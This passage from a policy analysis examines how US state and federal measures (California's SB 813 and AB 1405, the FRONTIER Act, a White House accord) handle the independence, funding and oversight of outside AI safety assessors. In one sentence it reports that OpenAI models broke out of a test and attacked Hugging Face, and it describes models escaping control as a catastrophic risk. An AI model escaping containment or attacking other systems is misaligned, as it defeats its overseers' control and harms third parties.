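McNerney revived the bill in January 2026. The new version replaced the Attorney General with a new state commission, renamed MROs independent verification organizations (IVOs), and removed the legal protection. The switch to a commission addressed the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint the year before that the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to judge assessors. Consumer groups had also asked McNerney that year to drop the legal protection altogether.

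This version had the strictest rules for the supervisors. Commissioners could not work for an AI developer during their term, own shares in AI companies except through funds, or take a job with an IVO within a year of leaving. The rules for IVOs became weaker. An earlier version had required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest regulations, while this one said only that the commission "may" write them. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes an objection from TechNet, an industry group, that the bill now lacked clear incentives. The objection was reasonable, since legal protection had been a developer's main reason to take part. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

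In June McNerney amended the bill to reserve two of the commission's seven seats for representatives of businesses that develop or deploy AI, and removed the rules on commissioners' shares and jobs. Industry groups had complained since 2025 that the bill excluded them. Giving them seats made the old rules unworkable, since a commissioner who represents an AI company can hardly be barred from working for one.

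The June version also gave government a larger role in deciding what counts as safe. The commission would write minimum standards for complying with state law and tougher "advanced safety standards", and IVOs would check AI systems against the advanced standards. This arrangement was close to Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also complained that the bill did not say whether the standards would go through notice and comment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) addressed both objections by suggesting that working groups could draft individual standards, and that McNerney could tie the standards' adoption to California's Administrative Procedure Act, the state law on how agencies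 make rules.

The commission would also have been expensive. In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that its ongoing cost would probably be tens of millions of dollars. The agency that was to house it had existed for only five weeks, and the state's technology department warned that the commission's work would overlap with duties under an earlier AI law. On 24 August McNerney removed the commission and gave a smaller job to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the technology department. Cost was probably the main reason, though the other complaints were also reasons to remove it.

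The two sets of state standards were dropped along with the commission. The agency will set criteria for IVOs and "identify" existing standards with the help of working groups, but the law does not tell it to decide how much risk is acceptable. An IVO will propose its own benchmarks and metrics when it applies. Unless the agency makes its criteria stricter, private assessors will decide how much risk is acceptable, a choice Hadfield and Clark wanted voters' representatives to make.

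### Two days in August

The 24 August text barred an IVO from having any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The version two days later dropped the word "financial" and added a sentence allowing IVOs to take payment from that company at market rates.

The Senate's analysis for the final vote does not explain the change, but one practical reason is that a ban on financial dependence, read strictly, might have disqualified any assessor that relied on fees from the developers it judged. With no levy or public fund to replace those fees, few assessors could have applied. The state could instead have capped the share of an IVO's income from any one client, but the final law has no such cap.

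The Assembly's summary of the 26 August version still includes a requirement that IVOs be "financially independent". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires only that financial relationships not affect an IVO's judgement. This difference could matter in Illinois, which will require financially independent auditors but has no authority that decides who qualifies. A developer there might cite its auditor's California designation, which would be some evidence of competence but would not show that the auditor is financially independent.

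Anthropic supported the final bill. Its own policy framework, published in June 2026 and quoted by the Assembly privacy committee, had recommended government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. SB 813 provides neither kind of funding. Anthropic's letter of support called the bill a "simple but important step" and said there was more work to do.

### What the law asks of an IVO

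The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how assessors apply, which criteria they must meet and how they can lose their designation. The clearest independence rule is the ban on contingent fees discussed earlier, under which an IVO may not accept terms that make its payment, or the amount, depend on the result.

The limit to "reasonable market rates" might stop a developer from rewarding a lenient assessor with an inflated fee. It will be hard to apply at first, because too few frontier models have been evaluated to establish a normal price. It also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict assessor the following year.

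The agency must also consider whether an IVO is free of operational and management dependence on the company, and free of its control when reaching conclusions. Accenture would be a difficult case because it has staff inside Anthropic and does other business with the company. The law does not define operational dependence, so the agency would have to decide whether those ties amount to it. In 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee criticised the first version for setting no threshold for independence, and the enacted law still sets none.

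An IVO can lose its designation, but the agency will write the procedure. In doing so it must consider six grounds:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentation in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

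Earlier versions went further in three ways. Designations expired after three years, so assessors had to reapply. The state could revoke a designation if new technology had made the assessor's methods obsolete, or if a certified model caused serious harm, even without proof of misconduct. Dropping that last ground protects careful assessors from losing their status through bad luck, but it also protects lenient ones, because the agency must now find fault with their conduct.

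The threat of losing a designation is also weak because SB 813 reserves no work for IVOs, so an assessor that lost its designation could still sell AI evaluations. In the invented example from the first section, an honest report cost the assessor $4 million on average, and a lenient one had a 5% chance of exposure. The designation would have to be worth more than $80 million to the assessor for the threat of losing it to outweigh that cost on its own. A voluntary label for a new kind of business is unlikely to be worth that much.

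SB 813 also does not provide for rechecking finished assessments. The agency could perhaps make rechecks a condition of designation, but it would need money and experts, and the commission was cut from the bill partly because of that cost.

### Reports and redactions

Each IVO must send a yearly report to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency takes until the deadline to set its rules, the first reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest. A report must summarise the IVO's standards and methodologies, and describe any changes to the information in its application and any changes to governance policies or funding sources that bear on conflicts of interest.

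An IVO has to report only changes in its funding, so one that has always received most of its income from one developer would have nothing to report. The law also does not require it to disclose each client's share of its income, though the agency could ask about this in the application. The January 2026 version was stricter, requiring each IVO to audit its funding sources and board every year and send the findings to the commission.

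An IVO may redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In any published version, it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years. Some secrecy is necessary to protect test questions, but "trade secrets" could cover much of an assessor's methods. The clause also seems to allow redactions in the copy sent to the agency, which needs the full text most.

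### Who can comment

SB 813 gives outsiders no right to comment on an IVO's methods. The IVO proposes them in its application, the agency considers them when it decides whether to designate the IVO, and the yearly report summarises them. The law does not require anyone to publish a draft method, invite criticism or answer it at any of these stages. It also does not clearly require the yearly reports to be public.

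The January 2026 version came closer. The commission would have kept a public registry of IVOs and the standards they reported, published its own findings and had a duty to "facilitate comment" from researchers, civil society, industry and government. An outsider could have compared two IVOs' standards and told the commission that one was weaker. But the bill did not require anyone to reply, and the commission could not alter an IVO's plan. McNerney's June rewrite removed the registry and the duty to facilitate comment.

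Outsiders have somewhat more influence over the state's criteria for choosing IVOs. The agency must publish the criteria and hold working groups to gather views on them, then report the groups' findings to the legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors". Including competitors makes it harder for one company to get a rule that suits it alone, but does nothing to prevent rules that suit all of them, such as a loose definition of independence.

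Consumer, labour and civil society organisations have no guaranteed place in the groups. The agency must consult them only "as appropriate", along with others, including AI companies. The companies that IVOs will judge are therefore guaranteed a part in the agency's discussions of who may judge them, while the people whom AI might harm are not. The agency can correct this by inviting them, since the law's list of members is a minimum.

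The law also leaves open whether the criteria will go through public comment before they take effect. It does not mention the Administrative Procedure Act, despite the Assembly privacy committee's suggestion, but the act may apply anyway. In estimating the cost of the earlier commission, the Assembly Appropriations Committee assumed that staff would have to take its standards through the act's rulemaking process. Anyone will be able to object to a criterion on the record if the agency follows that process, but if it relies on the working groups alone, the public will see little more than the finished criteria and a report on the groups' findings.

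### Why would a developer take part?

SB 813 states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to build or release AI in California. *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework "voluntary". Developers that take part get no immunity or presumption of reasonable care. The law says only that if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

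The Business Software Alliance, an industry group that opposed the bill to the end, feared that this clause could make voluntary audits expected in practice. That might happen if juries came to see a developer without an audit as careless. But the clause does not mention how strict the audit was. A developer that wants evidence for a future lawsuit therefore has a reason to hire an assessor, and to choose one that is unlikely to criticise it.

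SB 813 may matter more as preparation for mandatory audits. An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required yearly outside audits of large developers, but the legislature removed that requirement. Industry groups argued that year that AI auditing had no professional standards, no oversight of auditors and no way of guaranteeing their independence. The privacy committee saw this as the main obstacle to mandatory audits. SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, start to remove that obstacle. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that the bills were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but that California could help set the rules for one.

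A mandate built on this framework would also keep the framework's weaknesses. Rules that seem adequate for voluntary assessments could become the minimum for compulsory ones, where developers have much more to lose from a bad result.

### The registry of auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, has more detailed independence rules. According to the legislature's official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines this as an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

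A registered auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with a client while taking part in that client's audit. It also may not do an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. According to the digest of the 2025 version, an auditor could not join a client within 12 months of auditing it, or audit a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The digest of the enacted version mentions only the ban during the audit. An auditor could apparently finish a favourable report and start work for the client a week later, unless the agency decided that the prospect of a job had already impaired the auditor's independence. The shortage of experts is an argument for leniency, but a developer's job offer is also especially tempting in such a small field.

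AB 1405 does better at exposing misconduct. Anyone can report an auditor through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. An unregistered auditor cannot legally sell covered audits, so removal is a much stronger threat than losing a designation under SB 813. Auditors' yearly registration fees go into a fund for running the registry, though the legislature must approve the spending.

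Licensed accountants and accounting firms are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. When the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This avoids giving accountants two sets of rules, but the board would have to judge misconduct in AI audits, where it has little experience.

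The registry may also miss the assessments that matter most for catastrophic risk. In its letter on SB 813, Anthropic distinguished audits, which check a company's internal controls, from the work of IVOs, which test the models themselves. Under SB 813, an IVO does not have to carry out compliance audits to register, although the bill defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor. An organisation that only tests whether a model could help build a biological weapon might therefore never do a covered audit. It would then be subject to SB 813's looser independence rules but not AB 1405's stricter ones.

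### Connecticut, New York and other states

TechNet argued against SB 813 by pointing to the variety of state schemes, including a pilot in Connecticut and an IVO proposal in Ohio. It warned that developers could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices". Because California's law is voluntary, that is mostly a future problem. But independence is already at risk, because assessors could shop among states as developers shop among assessors. An assessor that California turned down could seek approval from a more lenient state and advertise that instead.

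Connecticut's pilot, part of Public Act 26-100, allows up to five IVOs, whereas California's law sets no maximum. A cap makes it harder for a developer to find a lenient assessor because there are fewer to try. It also gives each IVO more clients to lose if the state withdraws its approval. If a dozen frontier developers were spread evenly across five IVOs, each IVO would have 2.4 clients on average. Under the formula in the previous section, with a 40% chance of losing a client over an honest report, honest reporting would be more profitable if the chance of exposure were above about 17%, compared with 40% for an IVO with a single client. But a state with five or fewer IVOs may be slower to remove one.

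New York has two bills on AI verifiers, S10373 in the Senate and A11636 in the Assembly. Virginia has taken up the idea through a study.

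## The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress

A bill in the US House of Representatives would require the largest AI developers to undergo outside assessment, which California leaves optional. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on 23 July 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license IVOs and would require each very large developer to hire one.

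LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, hoped that a committee would amend and vote on it in September. According to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), he also wanted explicit rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Three senators, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating a different bill, which Semafor described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in mid-September that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterm elections.

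Bills that have not passed by the end of this Congress in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Smith thinks the midterm results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). But Londono points out that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). For now, outside auditing at the federal level depends on voluntary promises that companies made to the White House in September 2026.

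### Two kinds of outside check

A developer's duties under the bill depend on its size. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Yearly compliance audit |
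| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The compliance auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, a published document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor must be competent but needs no licence. A developer could pass by following a weak framework, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for them. An IVO judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, including for models that the developer uses only internally. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the audit to a quick check that a student's essay is complete and on topic, and the IVO's work to judging the essay's arguments.

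Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could be a loose standard. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe it might cause would do $1 trillion in damage. On a simple reading, the safeguards would be adequate if they kept the chance of that catastrophe below 10%. An IVO would also need to judge the model's benefits, which safety testers have no special ability to forecast. The developer's own projections might be the best evidence available.

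A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. IVOs would not have to assess smaller harms.

King supports the bill but sees two gaps in its thresholds. A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to count as very large, so a laboratory with little revenue could spend far more than $10 billion without needing an IVO. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing-power threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power might escape the law altogether.

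Under the bill, a compliance auditor and the developer it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The bill allows ordinary fees, however large a share of the auditor's income they make up. Illinois's requirement that auditors be "financially independent" could turn out to be stricter, but the federal bill would probably displace it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the Illinois law among those the bill's preemption clause is meant to override. California's SB 813 would probably survive because it places no obligation on developers.

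The two checks also have different access rules. A developer may require a compliance auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. It may impose only reasonable restrictions on an IVO, and these must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any important limit in its report.

### Getting and keeping a licence

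An applicant for an IVO licence must show that it is independent of "the artificial intelligence industry". California's law is narrower and covers only ties to the company under assessment. The federal test could disqualify an evaluator who assesses only Anthropic but owns shares in OpenAI, or a nonprofit whose main donor made a fortune from AI. Accenture, which builds its own products on a developer's model, would also struggle to meet it.

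As in California, though, a very strict reading of independence would disqualify any applicant that depended on developers' fees. The FRONTIER Act leaves the Under Secretary to define independence, with 180 days from the bill's enactment to write the rules. Those rules would also have to cover how to treat former employees of developers. King hopes that engineers who used to work at major AI companies will help set up IVOs, and many of them probably still own shares in those companies.

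IVOs would have to report their funding sources and revenue, and audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The funding reports, unlike California's yearly reports, would show if an IVO had always depended on one developer. The bill does not require anyone to publish this information, so the public might not learn about it.

The grounds for losing a licence are stricter than California's. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

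- the IVO's plan for assessing developers is materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO has departed from that plan in a way that seriously impairs its work
- a material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry
- new technology has made its methods obsolete
- it has failed to meet its legal obligations
- models that it verified lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk

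The last ground applies even without proof that the IVO was careless or that anyone has been harmed. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it identified the fault in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to carry the remedy out. This gives an IVO a selfish reason to report faults in writing. But a careful IVO could also lose its licence over a fault that nobody could have found, which might make the Under Secretary reluctant to reach the finding.

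A licence would be worth much more than a California designation because very large developers could not use an unlicensed assessor for the compulsory work. The threat to revoke it would still be credible only if other IVOs could take over.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs, including how independent they are from the industry, what threatens that independence and what Congress or the government should change. These reports would be a check on the regulator as well as the assessors, since the office does not answer to the Commerce Department, but it could only recommend changes. Its first report would be due within a year of enactment, probably before any IVO had completed a compulsory assessment. The rules alone could take six months, and developers would then have up to a year after the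 first suitable IVO received its licence.

### Reports and repeat assessments

An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore could not withhold a bad report, or negotiate over a finished one, before the government saw it. The bill does not forbid an IVO from showing the developer a draft, so the two could still negotiate before the report is finished.

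The next stage gives the developer more control over what the government sees. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any faults, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether those steps are adequate. The IVO sends this second opinion only to the developer, which passes it on to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. A developer that materially misrepresented the opinion would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

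The FRONTIER Act does not directly require a developer to make the corrections that an IVO recommends. Unless the Under Secretary's rules add such a duty, a developer that refused might face only an unfavourable opinion in the government's files. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, however, it must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary determination and for renewable periods of 90 days after a full finding. Honesty could hurt an IVO's business most in this case, because few developers would want to keep an assessor whose referral had shut down their main product.

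Government could also order extra assessments at any time. The Under Secretary could use them to repeat an earlier assessment, check whether a developer had corrected a fault, or examine a model after an accident or a major change. Repeating assessments could discourage leniency. Suppose six developers count as very large and three IVOs have two each as clients. As in the earlier example of a regulator with two clients, an IVO is better off being honest if the chance of exposure is above 20%. There would be at least twelve reports a year on the six developers. If the Under Secretary ordered repeats of three assessments chosen at random from twelve, and the second assessor always caught leniency, the chance of exposure would be 25%, above the 20% threshold.

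That would not take many repeat assessments, but the bill requires none. It also does not specify whether a different IVO must do the repeat assessment, who would choose that IVO or who would pay. A developer that could choose the second assessor could look for a lenient one again. The Under Secretary would need expert staff to run the checks, but the bill authorises no money for them. The only fees it creates would pay for a register of developers.

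### Who hires the IVO, and who can sue it?

The developer would still hire an IVO "of its choice", as King notes, so LawAI's objection to letting developers hire their own referees applies to this bill too. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a levy and a third party to assign assessors, but the bill includes neither. It also sets no minimum length for an engagement and does not require a developer to explain why it has replaced an IVO.

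King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants an assessor that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That may well be true, but these preferences don't reward strictness, and a competent assessor that asks for less evidence will tend to be quicker and cheaper. The incentive to be strict would have to come from the government's power over the licence, which King also mentions.

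The bill bans mutual financial interests and pay that depends on the result for compliance auditors, but does not repeat these bans for IVOs. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and would very likely include similar bans. Still, Congress would be leaving the rules for IVOs, whose check is more important, to an official whom a future administration could replace, while fixing the rules for the auditors' narrower check in law.

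Licensed IVOs would also have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal obligations could not be guilty of such misconduct. If a model that an IVO had passed caused a cyberattack with $5 billion of damage and no injuries, the victims could recover nothing from the IVO, even if it had been grossly careless.

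Assessors may need some immunity, because claims after a catastrophe could exceed what they could pay or insure, and few organisations might enter the business without protection. But the bill could have capped damages instead of almost abolishing them. Mandatory insurance would do nearly the opposite of granting immunity, by making the insurer pay when it misjudges a risk.

The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report but sets no fine for doing so. Its daily penalties apply to developers. General federal laws against lying to the government might cover such misrepresentations, but an IVO that is merely lenient has little to lose except its licence. In the formula from the first section, *L* is then roughly the value of the IVO's future business, and the system's independence depends on the government's willingness to take the licence away.

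### An IVO's methods, from application to report

An IVO's methodology first appears in its licence application. The applicant sends the Under Secretary a plan that sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe corrections, and who will do the work, including subcontractors. The Under Secretary can grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate. Expert panels may advise on this, but the bill has no rules on who sits on them, so developers' staff could take part unless the regulations exclude them.

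The Under Secretary's regulations must go through notice and comment, so the public could comment on the conflict-of-interest rules and the minimum requirements for assessments. Anyone could argue for a cap on the income an IVO takes from one client, or for tests that every IVO must run. Officials might not act on such comments, and a new office would have only 180 days to draft the rules, read the responses and answer them.

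The bill does not require anyone to publish an IVO's plan or take comments on it, so a biologist who could spot a flaw in an IVO's test for weapons knowledge might never see the test. The bill also does not require the Under Secretary to approve later changes to the methods, although an IVO can lose its licence for failing to follow its plan or for letting its methods become obsolete. An IVO could weaken a test and call the change an update, and perhaps nobody outside would know.

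The methods appear again in the assessment report, which must describe those the IVO used. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The company under assessment therefore makes the first decision about what the public sees. It may remove material only as far as reasonably necessary to protect:

- trade secrets
- cybersecurity or its own risk-prevention mechanisms
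- public safety or national security
- personal privacy

It must also describe and justify what it removed. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad, but researchers and journalists cannot.

Members of the public could not get the full report through a freedom-of-information request either. The Freedom of Information Act normally lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but the FRONTIER Act exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives under its section on IVOs. The exemption does not mention the plan, which applicants would submit under rules made through a different section, so a member of the public could request one. The government might reply that the plan counts as supporting material, or withhold parts of it under the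 existing exemption for confidential business information.

The Under Secretary could probably resolve this by requiring IVOs to publish their plans without the test questions, because the bill allows any other rules reasonably necessary to run the licensing system. Someone would have to ask for that during notice and comment, and developers and IVOs might both object.

### The June draft and the companies' proposals

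The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft was 269 pages long (*Congress moves at tech pace*) and also covered subjects such as AI literacy and the workforce. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the sponsors wanted public comments before introducing a bill.

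The draft drew plenty of feedback, mainly about preemption. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption clause. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it blocked so many state laws. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a bill with a much narrower preemption clause. According to King, Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

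Publishing the draft evidently helped to change the bill, though the best-documented change concerned the powers of states rather than the independence of assessors. The Senate negotiations were less open. Semafor reported in September that AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff feedback on the text of the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill. The public had not seen that text, so outsiders could not compare it with the companies' requests.

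The June draft would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the IVOs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. King adds that the draft authorised $100 million a year for the center. The FRONTIER Act instead gives the licensing job to the new Under Secretary. Because the center tests developers' models, this change fits Kalkar and colleagues' advice that a licensing body should not carry out evaluations itself. But it moves licensing decisions away from the government's main group of AI testers, and the new office would have to find its own experts. King suggests that the center could supply shared methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement.

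The FRONTIER Act also has no protections for employee whistleblowers, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the draft's main provisions. Their absence makes leniency harder to expose, because a developer's employee may be the only person who knows that the company withheld records from its IVO. The bill lets members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, but withholding a record is not one of those incidents.

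Anthropic's proposals differ from the bill mainly on funding for evaluators. The company recommended government funding and pooled funding, and the FRONTIER Act, like SB 813, provides neither. The two are closer on when government should step in, since the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the same trigger as Anthropic's own draft bill, an "imminent catastrophic risk", with almost the same figures for deaths and damage. The similarity is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill, because California's SB 53 had already used those figures in 2025. The FRONTIER Act also has IVOs judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, so they could find safeguards inadequate long before a danger became imminent.

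OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Fathom ranked OpenAI's proposal the weakest of three, but Fathom is an interested party. It once expected to qualify as an assessor itself and has since praised the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. Its objection to auditors without a government licence is still sound, because the government cannot threaten to revoke a licence that an auditor does not need.

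OpenAI has supported both government and industry setting the safety outcome. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes a September statement in which the company backed mandatory national requirements and also planned to work with other frontier developers on "industry-led standards". Those aims are compatible if Congress or an agency decides how much risk is acceptable and the companies work out how to measure it. If the companies' standards also set the acceptable level of risk, developers would choose both the auditor and the threshold for passing the audit.

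## Auditors hired by agreement: the White House Accord and evaluators' own rules

While the FRONTIER Act is still in committee, six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump said that AI firms should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

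### One page of promises

The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording, which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
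2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems are fixed.

In the third layer, the auditor checks only whether a company's controls operate as intended. A company that intends to test its models for biological risk once a year, and does so, meets that standard even if once a year is far too seldom. The auditor's job is close to the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, and nobody has the IVO's job of judging whether the safeguards are good enough.

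The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
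| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor could sign a contract without knowing which standards it must apply. It might even help write those standards, and would then be checking its own work.

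The signatories committed to minimum *internal* standards, which suggests that each company will write its own. They also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The companies under audit would therefore also set the standards, and the accord gives outsiders no draft to read and no way to comment.

The December wording is looser than September's because it omits the word "independent". A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The omission may just be shorthand, since the September promise still stands, but the companies had only four weeks to find an auditor.

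### What the accord leaves out

The accord has no rule on who chooses the auditor, so each company can choose its own and replace it without giving a reason. It has no rule on payment either, so the company will presumably pay, and the accord doesn't forbid a fee that depends on the result. It requires independence but doesn't define it or mention conflicts of interest, so Anthropic could probably count Accenture as its external evaluator even though Accenture builds products on Claude.

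The auditor reports to the board committee, and the text does not require anyone to show the report or the auditor's methods to the government or the public. Yet one stated aim of the four layers is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

The board committee is the accord's best protection for auditors. An auditor that reports to independent directors can take its findings to them without going through the managers whose work it criticises. The accord gives the committee oversight but does not say who hires the auditor. The protection would be stronger if the committee also hired the auditor and set its fee, because managers could not then threaten to replace it.

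Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no announced way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could handle misuse of AI, and Duball points out that the list omits the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC acts against companies that deceive consumers, so it would be the natural agency to pursue a company that advertised an independent audit it never had. Trump also doubted that outsiders could examine the models, saying, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

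The accord creates demand for outside verification. Investors and evaluators complained in February that too few companies wanted it, and now six of the largest have to buy it by the same date. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the agreement a start, and the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress copies the text into law, the law will have the same gaps.

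### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Two of the clearest complaints about these gaps came from people who sell audits. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI systems. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

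Desai gives the example of an audit firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the firm helped to design the controls, it has a reason to find that they work. Customers may read the report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the worst risks were outside the scope. Clients can control scope especially easily, because the parties settle it before the work starts and the auditor never has to write anything false.

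Desai wants the companies to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the auditors' work. Assessors would disclose their commercial relationships before starting.

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, openly makes the commercial argument that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones, as well as protecting the public, according to the summary of Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). When companies can shop for assessors, a firm that spends 1,000 hours on an audit will lose the contract to one that spends 200, unless somebody requires the full 1,000.

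Both firms would gain from the rules they want. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and requiring accreditation would favour firms that already have it over a small nonprofit whose staff know far more about language models. But Desai accepts that assurance professionals need to work with technical evaluators, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

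Anyone can check the criticism against one page of text, and the critics' interest doesn't make it wrong. But that interest may explain their choice of remedies. Disclosure and quality reviews would inconvenience audit firms somewhat. Desai's list omits having a third party assign auditors, which would take away the firms' control over which clients they get.

### The evaluators' own standards

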